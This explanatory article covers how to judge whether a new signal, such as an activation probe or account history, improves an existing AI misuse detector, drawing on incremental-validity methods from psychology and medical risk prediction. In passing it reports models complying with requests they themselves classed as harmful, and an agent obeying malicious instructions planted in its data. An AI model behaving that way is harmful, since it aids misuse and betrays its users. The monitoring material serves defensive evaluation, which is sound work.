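# Measuring the incremental value of a new signal over an existing AI misuse detector

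## What does it mean for a new signal to add value to a misuse detector?

A misuse detector is a program that looks for people seeking harmful help from an AI model, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run these detectors because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply. GovAI's August 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring as one of five practices that developers use against the most serious misuse. The other four are filtering the training data, further training of the finished model, controlling who gets access, and testing before release.

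No detector catches everything, so engineers keep proposing additions, such as reading the model's internal state as well as its text, checking what the same account did last week, or asking a second model. Testing such a signal on its own is fairly easy, but a signal that does well alone can add almost nothing to the detector the operator already uses, called the primary detector. The operator therefore needs to know how much the new signal would improve the primary detector. Psychologists face the same problem when they consider adding a new test to an old one, and they call the improvement incremental validity.

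### What a detector scores, and what follows a flag

A detector gives each piece of traffic a score, with higher scores indicating stronger suspicion of misuse. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags whatever scores above it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a setup for Google's models in which a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure, and otherwise the model continues its answer.

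Detectors differ in what they score. Kramár's team scored only what users typed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) scores the model's reply together with the request, because a reply can look harmless without the request. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) scores every token, or word fragment, as it appears in long sessions where a model acts as an agent and runs commands. From here on, the unit is the whole conversation, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A conversation is an attack if it is actually misuse, and benign otherwise.

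A flag can have slight or serious consequences. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes some cases to one that uses more, so a flag at the first stage only leads to a closer look. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. According to Anthropic's help pages, a flagged request on its model Claude Fable 5 switches the user to a less capable model, or pauses the conversation if the user has turned switching off. People may also review flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read the flagged material in context and then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. If they find an imminent and credible threat to others, the company notifies the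 police.

### Where a new signal might come from

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the inputs a detection system can use: the user's queries, the model's replies, the conversation so far, past interactions with the same user, the model's activations and its written reasoning. Most proposed signals draw on an input from this list that the primary detector does not yet use.

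An activation probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while producing each word. The model already computes these numbers, so running the probe takes little extra compute. A second text classifier reads the same text as the primary detector but uses a different base model or different training data. It may well repeat the primary detector's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two text classifiers were more closely correlated than the scores of a text classifier and a probe.

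Conversation context means the earlier turns in a conversation, which matter when the primary detector judges each message separately. Account history also covers earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues for using this history because some harmful intentions become clear only when someone views several interactions together, and the company's existing checks for customers whose data it does not keep evaluate each interaction by itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions, then examines the summaries for patterns across the account.

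The last signal is the model's own assessment of a request. Asking for it can add information beyond whether the model refused, because models sometimes answer requests that they recognise as harmful. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it classified as harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Those models are old now, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

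### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Suppose an operator has 1,000 attacks and 1,000,000 benign conversations, and knows which are which. The primary detector flags 900 of the attacks, so its recall, the share of attacks it flags, is 90%, and it misses the other 100. It also flags 1,000 of the benign conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

That rate is in the range that companies aim for. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their comparisons so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Even at that rate, more than half of the 1,900 conversations that the primary detector flags in the example are benign. If attacks were rarer than one in a thousand, the benign share would be even larger.

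Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms, and operators balance the two differently for different dangers. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* calls that model's safety checks "deliberately conservative" and says that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. An operator usually sets a false-positive budget, the number or share of benign conversations it is willing to flag, and chooses the lowest threshold that stays within it.

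Comparing false-positive rates can mislead if the rates were measured on different traffic or counted in different units. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold at which their probe flagged at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign sessions. At the same threshold, it flagged only 0.56% of the ordinary coding sessions in another collection. The unit matters because false alarms accumulate over a task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if a detector wrongly flags 5% of steps, and the errors are independent, 40% of harmless ten-step tasks will contain at least one false alarm. Alfano and colleagues counted whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless one.

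A detector often catches or misses most of an attack family, meaning a group of attacks that share one technique. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 2.4% of the attacks in one of their test sets and 42% in another. A detector with an overall recall of 90% can therefore catch nearly every attack in most families while missing nearly every attack in one.

### One standalone recall, two different results

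The operator now tests a new signal alone on the same conversations. It flags 600 of the 1,000 attacks, a recall of 60%, and 500 benign conversations, 100 of which the primary detector had also flagged. The operator decides to flag any conversation that either the primary detector or the new signal flags. The total number of false alarms is then the primary detector's 1,000 plus the new signal's 500, minus the 100 they share, or 1,400.

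The number of attacks caught depends on how many of the signal's 600 attacks were among the primary detector's 100 misses, which the 60% figure does not determine. That overlap is 10 attacks in case A and 60 in case B. In the last row of the table, the operator adds no signal and instead lowers the primary detector's threshold until it, too, flags 1,400 benign conversations.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | Of the 100 original misses, now caught | Benign conversations flagged | Extra false alarms per extra attack |
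|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary detector as it stands | 900 | – | 1,000 | – |
| Case A: new signal added | 910 | 10 | 1,400 | 40 |
| Case B: new signal added | 960 | 60 | 1,400 | 6.7 |
| Primary detector, lower threshold | 925 | 25 | 1,400 | 16 |

In case A, the operator would have done better to lower the existing detector's threshold than to buy the new signal. Lowering the threshold requires no engineering and catches 15 more attacks with the same 1,400 false alarms. In case B, the new signal catches 35 more attacks than the lower threshold does. The signal's own test results are the same in both cases (60% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.05%), so the operator can't use them to tell the cases apart.

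Conditional recall, the share of the primary detector's misses that the new signal flags, does separate the two cases. It is 10% in case A and 60% in case B. We would expect case B if the two detectors' successes were unrelated, because the signal flags 60% of both the misses and the attacks already caught (540 of 900). In case A, the same attacks are hard for both detectors. That could easily happen if most of the 100 misses belonged to one attack family whose technique also defeated the new signal.

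The possible gain extends beyond these cases, from zero, if all 600 attacks are among the 900 that the primary detector catches, to 100, if they include every attack it misses. Standalone recall guarantees a gain in attacks caught only when the new signal's recall is higher than the existing detector's. Alfano and colleagues report such a pair. At thresholds matched on benign sessions, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The text monitor therefore missed 27.3% of the passages, and at most 6.9% can have escaped both, since the probe missed only that many. The probe must have caught the other 20.4% or more, which is at least about 75% of the text monitor's misses.

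The table assumes the crudest way of combining two detectors. An ensemble, which merges several scores into one before applying a threshold, can flag a conversation that gets a mildly suspicious score from both detectors, and it might do somewhat better in case A. Cunningham and colleagues used an ensemble in the second stage of their cascade, weighting the probe 0.55 and the text classifier 0.45. The comparison is still between the ensemble and the primary detector at an equal number of false alarms.

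### Three claims in one phrase

A developer who reports that a signal "adds value" may mean that it carries new information, that it catches more attacks within the same false-positive budget, or that it is worth the expense and effort of using it. Each claim needs different evidence, and a signal can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

Case A shows how weak the claim about information can be. The primary detector leaves 999,100 conversations unflagged, and 100 of them are attacks, or roughly one in 10,000. The new signal flags 410 of those conversations, and 10 of the 410 are attacks, or one in 41. The signal therefore adds information to the primary detector's yes-or-no verdict. It is unclear whether it adds any to the underlying score. The 425 conversations just below the primary detector's threshold include 25 attacks, an even higher rate of one in 17, and the 10 attacks the signal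 finds may all be among those 25.

The word "new" also needs care when the signal comes from an activation probe. A model computes its activations from the text in front of it, so, as Gao proves, they contain no information about an attack that isn't already in the full text. An ideal classifier reading that text would gain nothing from them. Real classifiers are far from ideal, so a probe can still pick up information that a text classifier of limited size and training has failed to extract. Account history, by contrast, contains information that no analysis of today's conversations could recover, such as what the user said last week.

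To show that a signal catches more attacks within the same false-alarm budget, a developer has to fix a threshold beforehand and count the attacks caught, because a signal can rank cases well and still miss attacks at that threshold. Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in its data. Given one run in which the agent obeyed and one in which it did not, the probe scored the first higher about 92% of the time. But at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. That sample was two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, though a larger one would hardly have made the probe a useful alarm. A result also applies only to the budget at which it was measured. The table compares everything at 1,400 false alarms, so an operator who can tolerate only 1,000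 would have to raise the thresholds and run the comparison again.

Whether a signal is worth adding depends on the operator's circumstances as much as on the signal. The easiest drawback to measure is the extra computing. Alfano and colleagues' probe slowed the model's output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users when it shared the model's hardware, and by 0.6% when it had an extra processor to itself. Using account history reduces privacy. Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), while OpenAI has been testing a system that looks for patterns across interactions without giving its staff access to the content.

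The harm from false alarms is harder to quantify. They take up reviewers' time and affect people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) indicates the scale, with 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026. These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and of regional restrictions, and most banned users never appealed. Kramár and colleagues stipulated that the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate. Gao did not measure the burden of review or of wrongly blocked actions, and so makes no claim about whether the monitors would be worth deploying.

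In case B, the new signal appears to catch 60 additional attacks. The lower threshold would have caught 25 additional attacks with the same number of false alarms and nothing to build. The operator should therefore weigh the computing, stored data and engineering that the new signal requires against the other 35.

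## How do psychologists test whether a new measure adds to an old one?

In the 1950s, some specialists in psychological testing began to argue that a new test for choosing employees should improve on the predictions employers could already make. Lee Sechrest turned this into a general requirement in 1963 and named it incremental validity. According to Hunsley and Meyer's *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (2003), Sechrest thought a test should do more than predict better than chance. He thought it should at least improve on what a clinic can easily learn from a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and that it should add something to simpler and cheaper tests.

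Lewis Goldberg later tested commercial personality questionnaires in a similar way, by building free counterparts to them. Hunsley and Meyer report that in the early results the commercial versions were no more reliable than the free ones and had no clear incremental validity over them. Extra material can also add little when it repeats what the assessor already has. In a 1984 review, Howard Garb found that assessors who already had an interview transcript did not become more accurate when they were also given the videotape.

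### The change in R²

Psychologists usually measure the improvement with regression, which finds the weighted sum of scores that comes closest to the outcome. R², which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the outcome that this sum accounts for. With a single predictor, R² equals the square of that predictor's correlation with the outcome. In a hierarchical regression, the researcher fixes the order of the predictors in advance, fits the old measure alone, and then fits both together. The increase in R² is the new measure's contribution.

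The order in which the measures are added matters because the first gets the credit for everything that both could predict. *The predictive validity of a situational judgement test and multiple-mini interview*, a study of entry to postgraduate medical training in Australia, gives results in both orders for 395 trainees' marks in a clinical exam. The interview alone had an R² of 0.21, and the judgement test alone had 0.20. Adding the second measure raised R² to 0.29 in either order. Either measure could therefore supply about 0.12 of the total, which is credited to the one added first.

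Hunsley and Meyer call findings of this kind "doubly conditional". Like any result about a test, they depend on the people studied and the outcome chosen, but they also depend on which measures the researcher entered earlier. Hunsley and Meyer advise against letting software pick the order from the data, because the order will then reflect chance patterns in the sample. Even when the order is fixed, chance can inflate R². A new predictor can't lower R² on the data used to fit the weights, and adding a column of random numbers would raise an R² of 0.36 by about 0.007 on average in a sample of 100 people.

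With two predictors, three correlations determine the result. Call the old measure's correlation with the outcome r1, the new measure's r2, and the correlation between the two measures r12. Then

R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

Subtracting r1², which is the R² of the old measure alone, leaves the gain:

gain = (r2 − r1·r12)² / (1 − r12²)

If the new measure predicted nothing beyond what it shares with the old one, its correlation with the outcome would be r1·r12. The gain depends on how far its actual correlation, r2, is from that product. Suppose r1 is 0.6 and r2 is 0.4.

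| Correlation between the measures (r12) | r1·r12 | R² with both | Gain over 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.520 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.373 | 0.013 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.378 | 0.018 |

The new measure is equally good on its own in every row, but the amount it adds to the old one ranges from large to zero. The gain returns in the last row, where the overlap is even greater, because the regression gives the new measure a negative weight and so subtracts something irrelevant from the old one. A misuse detector that gives too much weight to technical vocabulary could benefit in this way from a signal that measures technical vocabulary and is useless by itself.

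### Hiring tests, and a baseline that changed

The best-known tables of incremental validity come from research on hiring. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) used 85 years of studies to estimate how much each of 18 other methods would add to a test of general mental ability in predicting job performance. They estimated that the ability test alone had a correlation of 0.51 with job performance. They report each method's gain as an increase in R, the square root of R².

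| Method | Correlation with job performance | Correlation with ability test | Gain in R over 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Biographical data | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0 | 0.09 |

Integrity tests, which employers use to avoid hiring people likely to steal or to drink at work, predict performance less well than job knowledge tests do. But they improve prediction twice as much when added to an ability test, because their scores are unrelated to ability. An employer who chose the second test by its own correlation with performance would have picked a work sample test, which adds less than an integrity test. These gains depend on estimates of how much each test overlaps with ability, and some of those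 estimates were guesses. Schmidt and Hunter had no data on how reference checks correlate with ability, so they assumed zero and noted that any larger figure would reduce the gain.

Later research cast doubt on the figure for the ability test. Employers who hire by test score end up with staff whose scores vary little, which weakens the correlation between score and performance among those staff. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain an error they had identified the year before. Researchers had taken large adjustments from studies that tested applicants and applied them to studies of existing employees. Most of those employees had been hired on other grounds, so the correlations needed little or no adjustment.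 About 80% of the studies were of existing employees. Without the excess adjustment, the ability test's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and a separate analysis of 113 studies from this century put it at 0.23.

This changed the value of the other measures in the table. The structured interview's correlation also fell, from 0.51 to 0.42. But if we put the new figures into the formula and keep the old overlap of 0.30, the interview's gain over the ability test rises from 0.12 to 0.15, while the ability test's gain over the interview drops from 0.12 to 0.04. Sackett and colleagues found the same pattern in a combination of six methods. Removing the ability test cut the combination's correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic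 matrix*, likewise conclude that leaving ability tests out generally has little or no effect.

Oh, Le and Roth objected to the revision, arguing that the narrowing of scores can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but say this would require a very selective employer whose original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the test under study, which they consider implausible as the typical case. The dispute is about the old measure, but its outcome determines how much the new ones are worth. Similarly, an operator who overestimated the primary detector's recall would expect too few misses and so underestimate the usefulness of proposed additions.

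### When people combine the evidence

Regression gives a useless measure a weight close to zero, but people may give it more. Garb, Wood and colleagues (2002), in *Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical Practice*, report that psychologists in research studies often became less accurate when they received results from projective tests, such as the Rorschach inkblot test, in addition to other information. The decreases were not always statistically significant. In one study, by Whitehead, psychologists and advanced graduate students tried to tell groups of patients apart, such as people with schizophrenia from people with bipolar disorder. They were right 76% of the time with a standard personality questionnaire, the MMPI, 58% with the Rorschach, and 74% with both.

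The second test brought no improvement, which is a stronger finding than the small two-point drop. Garb and colleagues suggest that an invalid test makes psychologists more confident without good reason when it agrees with the other evidence, and may lead them to abandon a correct judgement when it disagrees.

Extra data can help clinicians as well. Hunsley and Meyer describe a 1981 experiment in which six trainee doctors diagnosed 13 patients referred for neurological assessment, and were significantly more accurate when they also had the MMPI results. The sample is very small, but the design is right for the question because it compares people's decisions with and without the new information. Hunsley and Meyer point out that a gain in a regression doesn't establish that practitioners who use the measure will predict any better. An operator who plans to have human reviewers weigh a new signal's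 score would need to test the reviewers, ideally by showing them the score for a random subset of cases and withholding it for the rest.

### Two noisy measures of one thing

A new measure may contain no new information even when a formula combines it with the old one and the gain is far too large to be chance. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, explain why with a textbook example. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths rise together because both rise on hot days, and controlling for temperature removes the relationship. They simulated 120 days for which the researcher has only people's ratings of how hot it felt, not thermometer readings. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. It fell to 0.33 after controlling for the ratings, and to about zero after controlling for the actual temperature. In 10,000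 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths "over and above" the heat ratings 92% of the time.

The heat ratings measured temperature poorly, so they left some of its effect unaccounted for. Ice cream sales, also a poor measure of temperature, accounted for part of the rest. Psychologists describe how noisy a measure is by its reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects the thing measured rather than random error. The heat ratings had a reliability of 0.4, which Westfall and Yarkoni consider fairly typical of a single questionnaire item.

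The size of the effect is easy to calculate when two measures assess exactly the same trait. Suppose the trait correlates 0.6 with the outcome, and each measure has a reliability of 0.7, with errors unrelated to each other.

- Each measure's correlation with the outcome is 0.6 × √0.7, or 0.502, so the first measure alone has an R² of 0.252.
- The two measures correlate 0.7 with each other, because the trait is all they share.
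- Putting these numbers into the two-predictor formula gives an R² of 0.296, a gain of about 0.045.

The second measure captures only the trait that the first already measures, but it still helps because the random errors in the two scores partly cancel. In general, when the reliability is α and the trait's correlation with the outcome is ρ, the gain is ρ²·α(1 − α)/(1 + α). The gain is zero for a perfectly reliable measure, which has no error to cancel, and for one that is all error. It is largest when α is about 0.41, so a duplicate helps moderately reliable measures most.

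A larger sample makes the mistake more likely, because it lets the researcher detect even a small gain with confidence. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measures of one trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, where the trait correlates 0.5 with the outcome. They calculate that with 300 people, both measures will appear to make a separate contribution more than 65% of the time. That figure approaches 100% as the sample grows.

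To correct for measurement error, Westfall and Yarkoni propose a structural equation model, which estimates the error in each measure and then tests how the underlying traits relate to the outcome. They tried it on data from 604 people who had completed two rival personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. Three traits, including extraversion, are supposed to be essentially the same in both questionnaires. Ordinary regression made the two versions of each trait look like separate predictors of many behaviours, but the structural model almost never did. The second questionnaire also has a scale for honesty and humility, which the first lacks, and this scale improved the prediction of some behaviours under either method. The correction therefore removed the apparent contributions of the duplicate traits but kept that of honesty and humility, which was probably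 genuine. The model requires an estimate of each measure's reliability, and where researchers have none, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values.

### Noise in a misuse detector

A detector's scores contain random error, even though it usually gives the same conversation the same score every time. If a developer retrained it from a different random starting point, or on a different sample of examples, some of the scores would change. This variation is the detector's noise, and combining the primary detector with almost any other reasonable detector will cancel some of it. Cancelling noise does not fix mistakes that every retrained copy would make, such as missing an attack family absent from all the training data.

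Suppose an activation probe raises a detector's R² by 0.045, as the second measure did above. The improvement in prediction is real. Sechrest noted that a measure can add to others merely by being more reliable, and Hunsley and Meyer say that this is welcome if the aim is simply to predict better. But the gain doesn't show that the probe detects something the primary detector can't, because another noisy copy of the primary detector would have produced the same gain. A signal that was uncorrelated with the primary detector and correlated only 0.21 with the outcome would also have added 0.045.

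The difference affects what the operator should do next. In the worked example, a third copy would add 0.019 to R², and no number of copies could raise it above 0.36, the R² of a perfect measure of the trait. The unrelated signal would add its full 0.045 however many copies were already in place. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases with a second-copy control, which adds a retrained copy of the primary detector in place of the new signal.

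The outcome measure can also create false gains. Hunsley and Meyer give the example of predicting adolescents' diagnoses from ratings by parents, teachers and the adolescents themselves. If the diagnosis came from an interview with the parents, the parents' ratings will seem more accurate than they are, and the other ratings will seem to add little. For a detector, the outcome is the reference label, which the experimenter treats as the truth about whether a conversation is an attack. If reviewers see the primary detector's score before they decide, their labels will favour that detector. If the same language model supplies both the labels and the new signal, the labels will favour the signal.

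Even with sound labels, an increase in R² is hard to turn into a practical benefit. Schmidt and Hunter treat a 24% increase in a hiring method's correlation with performance as a 24% increase in its practical value. *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utity* (2026), which is about intelligence tests in schools, instead makes a test's value depend on how common the outcome is, how many cases the institution can handle and how serious each kind of error is.

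The two cases in the earlier example show how much R² can leave out. Each verdict counts as 1 if the detector flags the conversation and 0 if it doesn't. The primary detector's verdicts alone have an R² of 0.426, and the new signal adds 0.088 in case A and 0.100 in case B. These gains are nearly equal, although the signal catches 10 of the 100 missed attacks in one case and 60 in the other. Most of the gain comes from conversations that both detectors flag. In case A, 590 of those 690 conversations are attacks, compared with 310 of the 1,210 that only the primary detector flags. The signal is therefore good at confirming attacks the primary detector has already caught. That could help an operator reduce false alarms, but it doesn't help find the attacks the primary detector missed.

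## Which medical statistics measure added value, and which mislead?

Doctors estimate a person's risk of heart disease from a few established risk factors, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Researchers keep proposing additions, mostly biomarkers, which are measurable features of the body such as the level of a protein in the blood. To test a biomarker, they fit two models to data from the same patients. The old model uses only the established factors, and the new model adds the biomarker. An operator considering a new signal makes the same comparison, with the primary detector's score in place of the established factors.

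R² is one way to compare the two models, but doctors also need to know whether the biomarker would help them treat the right people. For about a decade from 2004, medical statisticians disagreed sharply about how to measure that.

### Strong associations, weak tests

The usual first step is a likelihood-ratio test. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the outcomes that actually occurred, and adding a biomarker can't lower it on the data used for fitting. The test statistic is

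LR = 2 × (ln L_new − ln L_old)

where L_old and L_new are the likelihoods of the two models. If the biomarker carries no information, LR exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples, so researchers take a higher value as evidence that the biomarker adds something.

The information may still be of little use. In case A of the running example, the new signal catches only 10 of the 100 attacks that the primary detector misses, and the operator would do better to lower the existing threshold. Yet if we apply the test to the conversations that the primary detector leaves unflagged, LR is about 91. (A test against the detector's underlying score, and not just its yes-or-no verdict, could give a much lower figure.)

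Medical papers often express the strength of an association as an odds ratio. For a marker that is either positive or negative,

odds ratio = [recall / (1 − recall)] × [(1 − false-positive rate) / false-positive rate]

Epidemiologists traditionally regard an odds ratio of 3 as strong. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, pointed out that a marker of that strength is poor at identifying which individuals have a disease. If it flags 10% of healthy people, it finds only 25% of those with the disease. To find 80% of them, it has to flag almost 60% of healthy people.

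They found the same gap when they added one blood test for pancreatic cancer, CA-125, to another, CA-19-9. CA-125 had an odds ratio of 2.54 after they accounted for CA-19-9, with a p-value of 0.002, so chance was an unlikely explanation. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, CA-19-9 alone detected 68% of the cancers, and the two tests together detected 71%.

Misuse detectors operate at much lower false-positive rates, where a signal can perform poorly despite a very large odds ratio. The signal in case A has an odds ratio of about 277 among the conversations that the primary detector leaves unflagged.

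### The change in AUC

Pepe and colleagues preferred to compare ROC curves. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. It is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The added value of a biomarker is then

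ΔAUC = AUC_new − AUC_old

Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, replied that doctors would discard most of the risk factors they rely on if they applied this standard. Cook used data on 26,901 women followed for an average of ten years. A model with age, blood pressure and smoking had an AUC of 0.76. Adding any one of three cholesterol measures raised it only to 0.77, although the likelihood-ratio test was highly significant for each.

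AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. If a high level of some biomarker triples a person's risk, it might raise one patient's ten-year risk from 1% to 3%, which makes no practical difference, and another's from 8% to 24%, which would have changed the treatment recommended by American guidelines at the time. Cook objects that a change in AUC doesn't distinguish between these two cases. A model could even have a perfect AUC if it gave a risk of 52% to everyone who later develops the disease and 51% to everyone else.

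This defence of weak markers applies mainly to predictions about the future. Whether a healthy woman will have a heart attack in the next ten years is partly a matter of chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model, one whose predicted risks match the observed rates in every group, can't fully separate the people who will have one from those who won't. If people's risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, its AUC could not exceed 0.83. Cook accepts that separating the two groups matters most in diagnosis, where a patient already has the disease or doesn't. Misuse detection is closer to diagnosis, because a conversation already is or isn't an attack when the detector scores it. An operator therefore has good reason to require a visible rise in recall at a tolerable false-positive rate, as Pepe and colleagues did.

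### Two measures of reclassification

Some researchers had begun to count how many patients a biomarker moved from one risk category to another. In one study of women, AUC rose only from 0.805 to 0.808, but about 30% of the women changed category. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2007) objected that many such moves are mistakes. If 100 people move up a category and 25 of them develop the disease, the other 75 were better classified before the move.

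They proposed the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which separates the correct moves from the mistaken ones:

NRI = [P(up | case) − P(down | case)] + [P(down | non-case) − P(up | non-case)]

Here P(up | case) is the share of people with the disease whom the new model puts in a higher risk category than the old one did, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A second measure, the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), needs no categories. It takes the average predicted risk of the cases, subtracts the average predicted risk of the non-cases, and compares the result between models:

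IDI = (mean risk of cases − mean risk of non-cases)_new − (mean risk of cases − mean risk of non-cases)_old

In data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, HDL cholesterol produced a significant NRI and IDI but no significant rise in AUC. Researchers adopted the NRI quickly. *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments* (Kerr, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2013 about 800 papers had mentioned the NRI and cited the paper that introduced it.

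Kerr and colleagues show that with two categories, here flagged and unflagged, the NRI is the change in recall minus the change in the false-positive rate. In the running example it is 0.0096 for case A, 0.0246 for lowering the primary detector's threshold, and 0.0596 for case B. All three look like improvements because the formula divides the extra attacks caught by 1,000 and the extra false alarms by 1,000,000 before subtracting. This amounts to assuming that catching one more attack is worth 1,000 false alarms. That figure is the ratio of benign conversations to attacks in the test data, and nobody chose it as a value judgment. If attacks were ten times rarer, it would be 10,000.

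Kerr and colleagues give an example with 5,878 people, 209 of whom had a heart attack or similar event. Adding a measure of calcium in the arteries to the usual risk factors gave an NRI of 0.164, with a risk of 10% as the dividing line. This NRI subtracts a deterioration of 0.027 among people who did not have events, a much larger group, from an improvement of 0.191 among people who did. The new model put about 40 more people with events into the high-risk group, but also about 153 more people without events, so it made more errors overall.

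Kerr and colleagues correctly conclude that the positive NRI hides the extra errors, but the calcium measure may still be worth using. A doctor who treats everyone above a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and the calcium measure added fewer than four for each additional necessary one. That judgement requires the two parts of the NRI separately, because this ratio can't be worked out from their total of 0.164.

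The IDI has a different weakness, which is that it barely distinguishes case A (0.088) from case B (0.100). In the running example, the IDI is the gain in R², because the gap between the two averages equals R² exactly when the predicted probabilities come from an ordinary linear regression.

### Rewards for useless markers

The NRI and IDI can also rise when the added marker is worthless. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (Hilden and Gerds, 2014) reports simulations in which the model that generated the data was known, so no other model could truly be better. Both measures could still show an improvement over that model when no information had been added.

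In the running example, suppose a developer only inflates the primary detector's scores, so that at the old threshold it now flags 925 attacks and 1,400 benign conversations. The NRI is 0.0246, even though the detector ranks the conversations exactly as before and its AUC has not changed. Multiplying every predicted probability by 1.2 would likewise raise the IDI by about 0.085, almost as much as the new signal does in case A. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), would correctly get worse, because the probabilities would be too high.

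Developers can produce the same effect by accident. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, simulated a population of 10,000 people and four markers unrelated to disease. They fitted the models to 419 people and tested them on the other 9,581. Because the training sample was so small, the useless markers got substantial weights by chance, which added noise to the predictions. AUC correctly fell, by 0.012. But the two-category NRI was 0.023, and a category-free version, which counts any change in predicted risk however small, was 0.129. Both were highly significant. Across 100 repetitions, the two-category NRI was significantly positive in 82% of the test sets and the category-free version in 62%, while the change in AUC was never significantly positive.

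Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, showed that the NRI is likely to be positive for an uninformative marker even on a large test set of people who played no part in fitting the model. Poorly fitting models can inflate the NRI in this way, but not the Brier score, net benefit or measures based on the ROC curve.

*Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (2014) was published as a reply to Hilden and Gerds in the same issue of the journal. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, describes a related suggestion by Leening and colleagues that researchers may need to recalibrate both models to the test population before judging the marker. Recalibration would undo the inflated scores in the example above, but it would not remove the arbitrary assumption that one attack is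 worth 1,000 false alarms.

### One test for new information

Researchers often run several significance tests on the same biomarker and get conflicting results. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) cites a study of the blood protein interleukin 6. The protein significantly predicted heart disease in a regression that included the established risk factors (p = 0.03), but the rise in AUC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not significant. Vickers and colleagues argue that both tests address the same hypothesis, that the marker adds no information to the old model, so researchers should choose one. They recommend a test within the regression, such as the likelihood-ratio test.

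The most common test of a change in AUC, DeLong's test, divides the change by an estimate of its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Vickers and colleagues tried it on simulated studies of 500 patients. With a useless marker, the likelihood-ratio test gave a significant result about 5% of the time, as it should, while DeLong's test did so at most 0.6% of the time. Because DeLong's test gave significant results so rarely, it also missed useful markers. In one setting, the likelihood-ratio test detected a useful marker in 60% of the simulations and DeLong's test in 10%.

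According to Cook's 2018 review, Demler and colleagues showed why. The old and new models are nested, meaning the new one contains every predictor in the old one. If the added marker is useless, its fitted weight is close to zero and the two models rank patients almost identically. The difference in AUC then doesn't follow the normal distribution that DeLong's test assumes. The NRI and IDI have the same problem, so their standard significance tests are unreliable too.

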